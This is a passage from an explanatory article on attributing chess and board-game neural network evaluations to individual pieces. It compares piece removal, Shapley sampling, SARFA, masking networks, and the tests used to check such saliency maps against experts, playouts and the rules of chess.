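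Dominik Janzing and colleagues took the opposite view. They treated attribution as a causal question about how the output changes when we change one input of the model and hold the others fixed. For that question, it doesn't matter whether the resulting combination of inputs ever occurs in nature. Requiring realistic combinations can give credit to inputs that the model ignores.

Suppose an evaluator gives White a bonus of 30 centipawns for a king on g1 and nothing for a rook on f1, but the two always appear together in the training games. The average bonus over all games is 10, so in a position with both pieces there are 20 centipawns to explain. If we fill in missing pieces realistically, the rook's presence on f1 implies that the king is on g1, and each gets 10. If we vary the pieces independently, the king gets 20 and the rook gets 0, which matches how the evaluator works.

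Deleting a piece from a board follows Janzing's approach, with an empty square as the only replacement. This is a reasonable way to find out which pieces a network's output depends on, although Frye's warning still applies, because dependence on artificial boards may reveal little about dependence on real ones. Neither position settles what a piece is worth in the game. Measuring that requires the evaluator to be accurate on the board without the piece, whether or not that board is realistic.

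### Empty squares and unknown squares

When a program deletes a black knight from f6, the evaluator scores a position in which f6 is empty, the diagonal through it is open, and no knight guards h7. The empty square is still information that the evaluator uses, so deleting the knight is different from leaving the contents of f6 unspecified.

To treat the square as unknown, we would have to average over what might be there. Suppose that, judging by the rest of the board, there is a knight on f6 with probability q and nothing otherwise. The score with the square unknown is qE(P) + (1 − q)E(P \ x), and subtracting this from E(P) gives

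(1 − q) × [E(P) − E(P \ x)]

This is the ordinary removal effect multiplied by 1 − q, which measures how surprising the knight is. If White's score is 0.50 with the knight and 0.75 without it, the removal effect is −0.25. With q = 0.8, the effect of hiding the knight is only −0.05. So a vital piece on its expected square can have a large removal effect but provide almost no information.

Hammersborg and Strümke built their alternative to piece removal on hidden information of this kind. They object that changing one piece can transform a position, which makes the piece's contribution hard to isolate, but they accept that it is useful to ask which pieces someone must see to judge a position correctly. Their solution is to train a second network, the masker, together with the chess network.

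The masker takes the full board as input and gives each entry in the 12 maps of piece positions a probability of staying visible. A random draw then keeps some entries and sets the rest to zero, and the chess network receives only the result. The two networks are trained together to reproduce the move probabilities of an existing strong network, while a penalty on the sum of the visibility probabilities trains the masker to hide as much as it can. After training, the visibility probabilities serve as the saliency map.

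Training the chess network with a masker avoids two difficulties of ordinary removal. Masked boards are not out-of-distribution, because the network has seen them throughout its training. The network also cannot use a piece the masker hides, because the piece never reaches the input, and no saliency map made by perturbing a finished network can guarantee this.

The results also show that the information a piece gives can differ greatly from its worth. In one mate-in-one puzzle, the king that White has to checkmate got a low importance. Hammersborg and Strümke suspected that the network could guess where the king was, because a castled king and its rook usually stand together in that corner. When they moved the king to a less likely square, its importance rose considerably. This fits the formula above, in which a predictable piece has a q close to 1. In another puzzle, the masker gave a very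 low importance to the bishop that should have made the winning move. The bishop could not be predicted from the rest of the board, and the network did not find the solution.

The guarantee can also fail because the masker has access to the whole board, so its choice of what to hide can convey information about the hidden pieces. For example, it could learn to leave a certain pawn visible only when the enemy queen is on the board, and the chess network could learn to treat the pawn as a sign of the queen. The saliency map would then credit the pawn rather than the queen. Hammersborg and Strümke concede that their method may obscure information more than it removes it. Training was also often unstable, and they had to shrink the masker and slow down the learning to make it work.

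The masks explain only the new network's choice of moves, since that is all it learned to reproduce, and they may not describe the strong network it imitates. They also cannot measure the importance of an empty square, because its input values are already zeros and hiding a square sets its values to zero. The chess network learns that a zero may mean either "empty" or "hidden", but it cannot distinguish the two.

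A transformer such as Leela's might distinguish more cleanly between a missing input and an empty square, because it takes the 64 squares as separate units of input. A program could in principle leave out the unit for f6, as vision transformers leave out an image patch, and keep the "empty" value for squares that really are empty. But Leela's network has never been used with a square missing, so it would probably need further training before its output was informative.

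### Boards compared with photographs

Despite these problems, boards are still better suited to ablation than photographs. Pálsson, who worked on saliency maps with Yngvi Björnsson, argues that games let researchers measure many aspects of explanations that would be costly or impossible to measure elsewhere. For example, putting a grey rectangle in the middle of a photograph produces an image no camera would have taken, whereas deleting a piece from a board usually leaves a complete position that two people could play. A minority of the resulting positions break the rules.

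Hammersborg and Strümke's objection doesn't really conflict with this. The difference between the two positions is part of what we want to measure when we ask what the piece is worth. That difference is a defect only if we wanted to hide the piece while keeping the position the same. A valid board may still be unfamiliar. Every board in Lan and colleagues' attack was legal, so the Go results count against Pálsson's side of the comparison too.

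Games have a practical advantage over images because an altered board has a right answer that we can look up or work out. There is no right answer for what a network should conclude from a photo of a dog with a grey rectangle over its head. If we remove a knight from a chess position, we can estimate e(P \ x) by comparing the quick evaluation of the new board with the result of a long search, and we can do the same for every other piece we remove. The estimate is only partly independent if the same network scores the positions at the end of the search. Endgames with seven pieces or fewer avoid this problem because tablebases list the result with perfect play, including for any legal board we make by removing a piece.

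## Can removing pieces explain why a move was chosen?

A valuable piece can be irrelevant to the chosen move. Puri and colleagues, who devised SARFA, illustrate this with a position in which Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, attacking both Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. According to their web page on the method, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), a white knight is important to the move because it protects b6, and Bb6 becomes a blunder if the knight is removed. White's queen, on d1, plays no part in the move. Without it White is much worse off, but Bb6 still compares about as well with the alternatives.

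To explain a choice, we therefore need values for moves as well as positions. Let Q(a) be the value of move a, meaning the evaluation after White plays it, and let Q′(a) be its value on the board without piece x. When the evaluation comes from a search, the value of the position is the value of its best move. In the following invented example, White is to move and has three moves, with values in pawns:

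| Piece removed | Move A | Move B | Move C | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Idle white piece | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Supporting white piece | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Black pawn | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The idle piece and the supporting piece have the same removal effect, but removing the supporting piece makes White switch from A to B, while removing the idle piece does not. The black pawn is modelled on the c6 pawn in Puri and colleagues' position. Removing the c6 pawn makes the bishop move Bb4 more attractive without changing the value of Bb6.

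### Two scores from Atari games

SARFA's two main predecessors came from research on Atari video games. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the screen and measured how much a network's policy π and value V changed:

S_π = ½ ‖π − π′‖²

S_V = ½ (V − V′)²

The double bars mean we square the change for each possible action and add the squares. Squaring removes the sign, so neither score shows whether a feature helps or harms the player. For a chess piece, the value score is half the squared removal effect, which is 0.5 for all three pieces in the example. The policy score does respond to changes in the choice of move, but it counts a change in the probability of any move, not just the chosen one.

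Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, painted over whole objects in Ms. Pac-Man with the background colour. They then measured the change in the value of the chosen action, â:

S = Q(â) − Q′(â)

A positive score marks an object that helps the player and a negative score one that harms it. In chess, we can split this score into two parts:

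Q(â) − Q′(â) = [E(P) − E(P \ x)] + [E(P \ x) − Q′(â)]

The first bracket is the ordinary removal effect. The second is how much worse the original move is than the best move on the altered board, so it is zero if the original move is still best. Only the second bracket concerns the choice of move. The brackets are 1 and 0 for the idle piece, and 1 and 1 for the supporting piece. An idle queen gets a high score because its removal effect is large, even though its second bracket is zero.

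Iyer and colleagues also tested whether their maps helped people predict what Pac-Man would do next. Forty participants watched short clips, then half saw saliency maps of the last moments and half saw ordinary screenshots. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. The maps helped with some clips. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to keep going down toward some pellets. In another clip, the screenshot group did better.

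### How SARFA compares moves

SARFA combines two measurements: how much a removal hurts the chosen move relative to the others, and how much it changes the other moves relative to each other. The program first finds the value of every move on both boards, using only moves that are legal on both. It then converts the values into shares with a formula called softmax:

p(â) = exp(Q(â)) / Σ exp(Q(a))

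The shares are all positive and add up to 1, and a better move gets a larger share. If a removal lowers every value by the same amount, the shares don't change, which is how SARFA filters out an idle queen. The drop in the chosen move's share is

Δp = p(â) − p′(â)

Next, the program leaves out the chosen move and calculates shares among the remaining moves, r(a) on the original board and r′(a) on the altered one. It compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

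D = Σ r′(a) ln[r′(a) / r(a)]

D is zero if the other moves keep the same shares among themselves, and it grows as those shares change. The program turns it into a similarity score, K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 when nothing has changed and approaches 0 as D grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two measurements:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either of its two numbers is low. A piece therefore scores highly only if removing it makes the chosen move worse and leaves the balance among the other moves largely unchanged.

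In the example, move A's share on the full board is e² / (e² + e + 1) = 0.665. Removing the idle piece lowers all three values by 1, so A's share stays at 0.665, and Δp and the score are both 0. Removing the supporting piece lowers only A's value, from 2 to 0, and A's share falls to 0.212. The values of B and C don't change, so D = 0 and K = 1. With Δp = 0.453, the score is 2 × 0.453 / 1.453, or about 0.62.

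Removing the black pawn also lowers A's share, to 0.259, but only because B has improved. B's share among the other moves rises from 0.731 to 0.953, which gives D = 0.17, K = 0.85 and a score of 0.55. Here are all the scores together, with the softmax shares serving as the policy:

| Piece removed | Greydanus, value | Greydanus, policy | Iyer | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle white piece | 0.5 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
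| Supporting white piece | 0.5 | 0.17 | +2 | 0.62 |
| Black pawn | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.55 |

SARFA handles the idle piece as intended, but it barely lowers the pawn's score. With K fixed at 1, the pawn would have scored 0.58, and the relevance term reduced that by only 0.03 because B was already the best alternative. B started with 73% of the remaining share, so however strong it became, D could not exceed −ln 0.731 = 0.31 and K could not fall below 0.76. The term works better when removing a piece improves a move that previously looked poor. If that move started with a thirtieth of the remaining share, D could reach 3.4 and K could fall to 0.23.

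It is also debatable whether the pawn should be suppressed. Puri and colleagues call the c6 pawn irrelevant because removing it doesn't affect Bb6. The knight explains why Bb6 works, but if a student asks why White played it rather than Bb4, the pawn is part of the answer, because Bb4 would be a better move if the pawn weren't there.

### Choices hidden in the formulas

SARFA's scores depend on the unit of evaluation, because softmax exaggerates large differences and flattens small ones. In pawns, the supporting piece scores 0.62. In centipawns, the moves are worth 200, 100 and 0, so A's share falls from almost 1 to almost 0 when the piece is removed, and the piece scores about 1. If we convert the values to winning chances with the Lichess curve, the three moves have nearly equal shares and the piece scores 0.08.

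The unit can even determine whether a piece appears on the map. If removing a piece lowers A from 2 pawns to 1.5, the score is 0.21 when evaluations are in pawns. When they are in centipawns, the score is practically zero, because A's share is close to 1 both before and after the removal. A SARFA map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit, and we can't compare scores from two engines that use different scales.

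Comparing only moves that are legal on both boards causes other problems. Removing the piece that moves also removes the chosen move, so the formulas can't give that piece a score without an extra rule, such as setting the move's new share to zero. SARFA also ignores moves that become legal only after a piece is removed, such as a winning move by White's rook along a file that a knight had blocked.

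SARFA also takes much more computing than calculating single removal effects. With 25 removable pieces and 30 legal moves, the program has to evaluate about 30 moves on each of 26 boards, or about 780 in all, while the removal effects alone would take 26 evaluations.

In return, the map depends on the move, whereas a map of removal effects would be the same for every move in a position. Puri and colleagues show maps for the three best moves in one position. The map for a queen move to d4 highlights a pawn on g7, because the queen protects that pawn from d4. The maps for the other two moves don't highlight it.

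### Tests with chess players

Puri and colleagues published their tests in 2020, using Stockfish 10, which still evaluated positions with a handwritten formula. In the main experiment, they gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods:

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus | Iyer |
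|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

Players with SARFA maps solved more puzzles and took less time. If all 40 players tried all 15 puzzles and the four conditions were equally common, each percentage comes from about 150 attempts. The gap of nearly 16 points between SARFA and no map would then be almost three times its standard error if the attempts were independent. The same few puzzles and players appear repeatedly, so the attempts were not entirely independent, and the result is encouraging but less certain than this calculation implies.

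The comparison with the earlier methods also contains a contradiction. In the paper's text, Iyer and colleagues' maps are "marginally better" than no map, but in the table, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map and took 25 seconds longer. Swapping the table's last two columns would not resolve this, since both earlier methods did worse than no map.

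According to the paper's introduction, SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and reduces time by 31% compared with existing approaches. In the table, however, the accuracy gains over the two earlier methods are 32 and 48 percentage points, and the time savings are 6% and 34%.

Even without these inconsistencies, the experiment would measure how useful the maps are as hints. SARFA's calculation requires the chosen move, which in these puzzles is the solution. A map that highlights the bishop, the knight that protects it and the two pieces it attacks reveals much of the answer. Using the solution doesn't guarantee a good hint, since Iyer and colleagues' score also depends on the chosen move and its maps appear to have misled players. Still, a comparison with puzzles that highlighted only the moving piece would have shown how much the rest of the map contributed.

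For a second test, Puri and colleagues asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the pieces that mattered to the correct move in each of 100 puzzles. A piece counted as important if at least two of the three marked it. They then compared SARFA's scores with these labels using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen important piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect agreement would give 1. SARFA reached 0.92, and its maps matched the labels better than either earlier method's maps did.

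Puri and colleagues also used the labels to test the formula. They tried Δp alone, K alone, and combinations of the two using an ordinary average, a geometric mean or the minimum. The harmonic mean agreed best with the experts. This supports the choice of formula, although they compared the variants on the same 100 puzzles that they used to report SARFA's accuracy.

They then removed one random piece the experts had considered unimportant from each position and recalculated the maps. The AUC was still 0.92. It was also 0.92 when they removed a piece SARFA had scored as unimportant. The second result is less surprising, because a low score often means removing the piece hardly changes the balance between the moves.

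### What does agreement with experts prove?

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that the expert labels show whether a map matches human reasoning rather than the agent's. They also warn that user studies may only measure how convincing the maps look.

Chess puzzles make the two kinds of agreement especially hard to separate. Without the knight on a4, Bb6 loses a bishop whoever is playing, so an expert and an accurate engine will both find that the move depends on the knight. Stockfish and Leela could reach Bb6 by different calculations, but if both judged the moves accurately on every altered board, and we put their values on the same scale, SARFA would produce the same map for both. A high AUC is therefore good evidence that the map identifies what makes the move work, but weak evidence about how the engine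 found it.

A faithful saliency map may score poorly on a test of agreement with human experts. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent for the game Pong that beat its computer opponent over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. Most experts would surely have marked the ball as important, so the map would have received a low score because it revealed something unexpected.

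Such conclusions need checking too, because people easily read intentions into a saliency map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three had additional or more direct experimental support. Researchers can test maps without relying on human judgement, for example by checking whether the highlighted features affect the agent's output.

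How much the distinction matters depends on what the map is for. A chess teacher wants to know why Bb6 is a good move, so agreement with experts is a sensible standard. The University of Debrecen thesis *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, which adapts LIME to chess moves, has a similar aim, since its explanations are meant to help teach novices. Someone who suspects that a network plays good moves for bad reasons needs a test other than agreement with experts.

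### Following the line of play

A move often works because of something that happens later. In another of Puri and colleagues' examples, White gives up the queen by capturing on h7. Black's king has to take it, and a white rook then gives mate on h5, because a white bishop guards the king's escape square on g6. SARFA highlights the rook and the bishop as well as the queen. It can do this from the position before the capture because Stockfish bases its move values on a search that reaches the mate. But the map doesn't show when each piece becomes important.

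Work on perturbation maps for chess continued after SARFA with *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (Fritz and Fürnkranz, 2021), a peer-reviewed paper presented at the IEEE Conference on Games. Molinari's 2023 thesis, *PVCFA* ("principal variation context feature attribution"), extends the removals along a selected line of moves, so the maps show how pieces take part in the whole sequence, not just in the next move.

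For example, in the queen sacrifice, removing the bishop is likely to have a much larger effect one move into the line than at the start. If the bishop is missing from the starting position, White can keep the queen and play something else, so the removal effect is limited by White's next-best option. After Black has taken the queen, White no longer has that option, and removing the bishop turns a forced mate into a position where White is a queen down.

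Molinari claims that the maps carry more information than SARFA's and that the method is provably faster. The code repository, *PVCFA*, contains results for the puzzles that Puri and colleagues used. The speed claim is plausible because Molinari describes the exploration as "actionless". If this means that the program evaluates each altered board without comparing moves, a line of five positions with 25 removable pieces each would need 130 evaluations, while SARFA would need 780 for a single position.

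But skipping the comparison would bring back the problem SARFA was designed to solve. An idle queen would have a large removal effect at every step of the line, even if it had nothing to do with the moves. More information about the line helps only if the map can separate the pieces that make the line work from those that are merely valuable.

Another way to explain a choice is to leave the pieces on the board and compare what happens after two moves. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, argue that a move's value depends on the continuations it allows and prevents. In their method, BinProp, a language model first writes simple yes-or-no rules about chess positions, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. BinProp keeps the rules that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain a move, it uses Stockfish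 18 to continue the game after that move and after a weaker alternative, then looks for rules that tend to be true in the positions following the move and false in those following the alternative.

This approach avoids the unfamiliar boards that removals create, because every position arises from legal play. It also addresses the student's question of why White played one move rather than another. But finding a rule that captures the real difference is hard. In one position, the rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the examples but did little to explain why one side was better. Press and Golubev therefore tested rules on new positions, including some that closely resembled the good continuations except that a later mistake had lost the advantage. A rule's score was its accuracy on the type of position where it was least accurate. With the language model Fable 5, the average score was 29.6%,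 compared with 3.1% when they only asked the model to propose rules for each position.

Press and Golubev do not claim to reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. Like Puri and colleagues, they used human judges, asking 15 titled players to choose between explanations from BinProp and from direct prompting. The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%), so the preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choices. Experts may agree more often on the different task of marking the important pieces in a puzzle. But a majority vote among three experts can hide disagreement, and an AUC of 0.92 measures agreement with the vote, not with each expert.

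## How can the attributions be checked?

Agreement with experts shows that a saliency map makes sense to chess players, but we need something else to compare the map with to check whether it is correct. A removal effect is the difference between two evaluations, so it is correct as long as the program subtracted properly. But the conclusions someone draws from it can be wrong, for example that the piece is worth that much in the game, or that a low-ranked piece hardly matters.

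For most neural networks, there is nothing to check an attribution against. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that an explanation of a complex network can be plausible, confident and wrong, because nobody knows independently how the network works. Games don't reveal this either, but a program can remove a piece, play the game out and see who wins. In some positions, such as checkmate, the rules also determine which pieces matter.

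### Playing on without the piece

In *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* (2022), Pálsson and Björnsson tested attributions by playing out games of Breakthrough. Their board had five columns and six rows, and each player started with ten pawns. A pawn moves one square forward, either straight or diagonally, and captures only diagonally. The first player to get a pawn to the far row wins, and there are no draws. Pálsson and Björnsson trained an AlphaZero-style network on 630,000 games against itself and explained its value output, which runs from −1 to 1. The network takes only the current board as input, so there are no earlier positions in which a removed pawn would still appear.

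They compared seven methods. Single removal (which they call occlusion), LIME and Shapley sampling all work by changing the input and evaluating it again. The other four use the network's internal calculations:

- Gradient × input measures how fast the output would change if an input changed very slightly, and multiplies this rate by the input.
- Integrated gradients averages such rates along a path from an empty input to the actual board.
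- GradientShap does much the same with added noise and randomly chosen points on the path.
- DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on an empty input and passes the differences back to the pawns by fixed rules.

For the main test, Pálsson and Björnsson took 10,000 positions from games the agent had played against itself. Each method ranked the pawns of the player to move. They removed the highest- or lowest-ranked pawn, let the agent finish the game against itself, and sorted the results into nine groups by the network's original evaluation. Here are the shares of games won by the player to move in the strongest group and in the even one:

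| Method | Strongest group, highest removed | Even group, highest removed | Even group, lowest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Single removal | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| GradientShap | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

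In the strongest group, removing the pawn ranked highest by single removal, LIME, Shapley sampling or DeepLIFT led to a drop of about 40 percentage points for the player. With gradient × input, the drop was only 24 points. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole pawn. Pálsson and Björnsson did not remove random pawns for comparison, so it is unclear how much of each drop would have occurred whichever pawn was removed.

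In the even group, removing the pawn that Shapley sampling ranked lowest raised the win rate from 0.51 to 0.58. If the group contained about 1,000 positions, the difference is about three standard errors and probably not due to chance. Pálsson suggests that losing an unimportant pawn may help a player avoid zugzwang, where every available move does harm. This seems doubtful, because a spare pawn normally provides harmless moves. Some of the removed pawns may instead have been blocking friendly pawns from advancing.

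Single removal did worse here. Based on the network's evaluations, losing the pawn it ranked lowest should have hurt the player least, yet losing that pawn lowered the win rate to 0.46. Errors in the evaluations may explain this. The lowest of up to ten estimates is often an underestimate, and single removal bases each estimate on only one altered board. Shapley sampling averages over many boards, so some of the errors cancel.

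The same games also show how accurate the network was on untouched boards. In the second-strongest group, its average evaluation was +0.67, which corresponds to winning about 84% of games, but the player to move won only 74%. The published table doesn't include evaluations made after the removals, so we can't tell how much less accurate the network became on altered boards.

### Removing several pawns, or none

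Pálsson and Björnsson next removed pawns one by one, starting with those each method ranked least important. They chose positions where the player to move had a slight advantage and played the game out after each removal. With a good ranking, the win rate should stay high for as long as possible. LIME and Shapley sampling did best, while single removal and gradient × input did clearly worse than the other methods.

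Redundant pawns could explain single removal's poor result. Suppose pawns A and B can each do the same job, worth 0.4, and pawn C always adds 0.05. Single removal gives A and B a value of 0, so the program deletes both before C and loses the 0.4. Shapley sampling gives them 0.2 each, so the program deletes C first and keeps the 0.4 until it deletes the last pawn. The program could avoid the mistake with single removal by recalculating the values after every deletion, because B's effect rises to 0.4 once A is gone. For ten pawns, this takes at most 55 evaluations of altered boards.

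In their last comparison, Pálsson and Björnsson tested the rankings without removing pieces. They found the pawn that eventually reached the far row and checked how highly each method had ranked it four plies before the winning move. LIME and Shapley sampling again did best. Single removal did worst of the seven methods, even though removing its highest-ranked pawn had caused the largest drops.

Pálsson and Björnsson say LIME and Shapley sampling succeed because they capture interactions between pawns. This fits one of their examples, in which White is to move and can win with the pawns on d4 and c3. Shapley sampling and LIME give high importance to a black pawn on b4, because without it White would have more ways to win. Single removal gives it little importance, presumably because the network's evaluation is already close to a win for White, so another way to win hardly changes it. Single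 removal can also give little importance to a winning pawn if a second pawn is about to break through.

But if White would still win without the pawn, single removal correctly gives it a low value. The pawn that reaches the far row isn't always the one that made the win possible. For example, Black may have to choose which of two pawns to stop, or may capture the leading pawn and let the pawn behind it recapture and advance to the far row. The comparison therefore measures how well a ranking predicts the next few moves, which is not quite the same as how much each pawn is worth.

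Ranking pawns simply by how far they had advanced might also do well, because four plies before the winning move, the successful pawn is at most three steps from the far row. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a second model to predict each pawn's attribution from simple features. The pawn's row accounted for about two-thirds of the total importance of these features for Shapley sampling, but just over a third for single removal. Shapley sampling evaluates many nearly empty boards, where an advanced pawn is hard to stop. The row can't fully explain Shapley sampling's better results, though, because integrated gradients depended on it just as heavily and did worse.

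### When a test resembles the method

Single removal has an advantage in any test that deletes one piece. It gives the top rank to the pawn whose absence produces the lowest evaluation, and the test then removes that pawn and measures how much the game results worsen. If the network's evaluations matched the game results perfectly, no other method could do better. A good score therefore shows that the network evaluates boards with one pawn missing fairly well, but it is weak evidence that the ranking is useful for anything else. Tests that delete many pawns one after another similarly favor LIME and Shapley sampling, which evaluate boards with many pawns missing.

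Huber and colleagues decided against deletion tests for their Atari agents for this reason, judging them too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. They used an insertion test instead. It begins with a completely covered screen, uncovers the pixels that the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the value of the chosen action rises. They ran it once with black as the covering and once with random noise. The similarity between map and test still mattered, as their scores for Pac-Man show:

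| Map | Test with black covering | Test with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version of occlusion did very well in one test and worse than a random map in the other. Grey is roughly the average of the random noise, which may be why the version with grey patches did well in one of them.

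Tests on photographs have the same problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests are often poor at distinguishing established methods from random maps. Board games largely avoid disagreement over the replacement because an empty square is the natural choice, but the tester still has to decide how many pieces to remove and in what order.

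*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises its rankings for the deletion and insertion curves, so a high score on those curves is no longer independent evidence that the ranking is right. Such optimisation can produce misleading attributions. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) describe an earlier method that searched for the smallest set of pixels that would keep an image classifier's answer at "bird" when random noise replaced the rest. It clearly beat its competitors, but the pixels it kept formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the photograph.

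The same problem affects checks of whether the attributions sum to the right total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this as one measure of faithfulness and notes that methods designed to sum correctly pass it trivially. Shapley values would pass and removal effects would usually fail, regardless of which explained the position better.

Wäldchen and colleagues' solution is a Connect Four contest that removes no pieces. During training, they hid the colours of up to half the pieces, so the network learned to play when it knew that a square was occupied but not by which player. In the contest, each attribution method chooses up to half the colours to reveal to its player, and the method whose player wins more games is judged better. Training made such boards familiar to the network, as it did with Hammersborg and Strümke's masks. The network still played well, choosing the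 best move in 39 of the 41 positions of a perfectly played game, as many as a network trained with full information.

The contest measures how much a player needs to know about a piece, not what the piece is worth. It is also hard to apply to chess, because a player who doesn't know a piece's type and colour cannot tell which moves are legal.

### Answers from the rules of chess

Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, built a dataset in which the rules of chess supply the reference answers. They took 30 million positions from Lichess games, divided almost equally between positions with no check, with check and with checkmate. For each position they marked the squares that explain the label:

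- For no check, they marked every square the opponent controls, since the king is not on any of them.
- For check, they marked the starting and target squares of all legal moves, which prove that it is not mate.
- For checkmate, they marked every piece whose removal would end the mate.

They call these answers "near ground-truth" because other explanations would be equally valid. They then trained a network to tell the three kinds of position apart, which it did with 99% accuracy, and compared several attribution methods with the marked squares. One of their measures was correlation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no correlation:

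| Method | No check | Check | Checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Gradient alone | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Single removal matches the checkmate answers almost perfectly, but this test favors it because Mücke and Pfahler defined those answers by removing pieces. If a network classifies the altered boards correctly, single removal must reproduce the answers. On the other two kinds of position, single removal has no such lead over other methods. That comparison is unfair to removal, because many of the marked squares are empty and removal cannot score an empty square.

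Mücke and Pfahler concluded instead that Guided Grad-CAM, another gradient-based method, came closest to their answers overall, and that integrated gradients came closest on checkmates. They relied on distances that depend on the scale of the map, such as the largest difference on any one square. The marked squares have a value of 1 and the others 0, whereas the removal effects were in the units of the network's output and could be several times larger. By the largest-difference measure, a blank map would score 1 on every checkmate, which is better than the best average among the methods they tested, 1.95. Correlation distance ignores scale, so it is more informative here.

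The checkmate results do support, without circularity, the conclusion that gradient-based maps often miss pieces on which the network's output depends. In one mate, a black queen on h5 attacks White's king on h3, a black pawn on f4 guards an escape square, and White's own pawn on g2 blocks another. Mücke and Pfahler show gradient-based maps that highlight the king and queen but give little weight to the two pawns, and they suggest that the maps may be picking up how often a queen near the king gives mate. But single removal identifies the essential pieces almost perfectly, so the network's output usually does change when one of them disappears.

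Even in checkmate, the rules determine which pieces matter only after we define what it means for a piece to matter. If a rook and a bishop both guard the same escape square, removing either one leaves the king mated, so the dataset marks neither for guarding that square. A method that split the credit between them would score worse, even though the mate depends on at least one of them being there.

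The rules can also serve as a check without removing pieces. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes internal features of a chess network and tests each description against a rule that a program can verify. When a feature was active, the rule usually held, especially for rare tactical patterns. Some features were often inactive even when the rule held, because their descriptions were broader than the features. These tests examine what the network represents and don't measure how much each piece contributes to its evaluation.

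### Randomising the network

An attribution method might produce sensible-looking maps that have little to do with the network. For example, a method that always coloured queens brightly would look reasonable in most positions, whatever the network had learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing attribution maps for image classifiers by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and making the map again. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) explains that if the map stays the same, it is probably generic and reveals little about how the network decides.

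Huber and colleagues ran this check on maps made by perturbation, using 1,000 screens from each of four Atari games. They randomised the network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. Most of the maps changed considerably. The exception was Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was random, even though this layer directly determines the agent's choice.

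The method's formula suggests why. If h is the activity of the last hidden layer and W the weights of the output layer, blurring part of the screen gives the score

S = ½ ‖W(h − h′)‖²

This score tends to be large wherever h − h′ is large, even when W is random, so a patch that strongly disturbs the hidden layer gets a high score whatever the output weights are. When Huber and colleagues changed the formula to consider only the chosen action, which uses a single row of W, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, so the formula was probably the cause.

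The result also depends on how we compare the maps. By one of Huber and colleagues' three measures, LIME's maps barely changed, because LIME had divided each screen into the same segments every time and that measure responded to the edges between them. Chessboard maps could cause a similar problem because the empty squares are blank in all of them, so comparing only the occupied squares would be safer.

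Some newer methods still fail the check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that one method, SplitLRP, ranked the pixels almost exactly as before, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

Single removal should pass easily because it uses only the network's output, which random weights almost always change. Passing rules out a serious fault but doesn't show that the ranking is right. A method could pass and still give a low rank to a pawn that is about to win the game.

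### Predictions and known mechanisms

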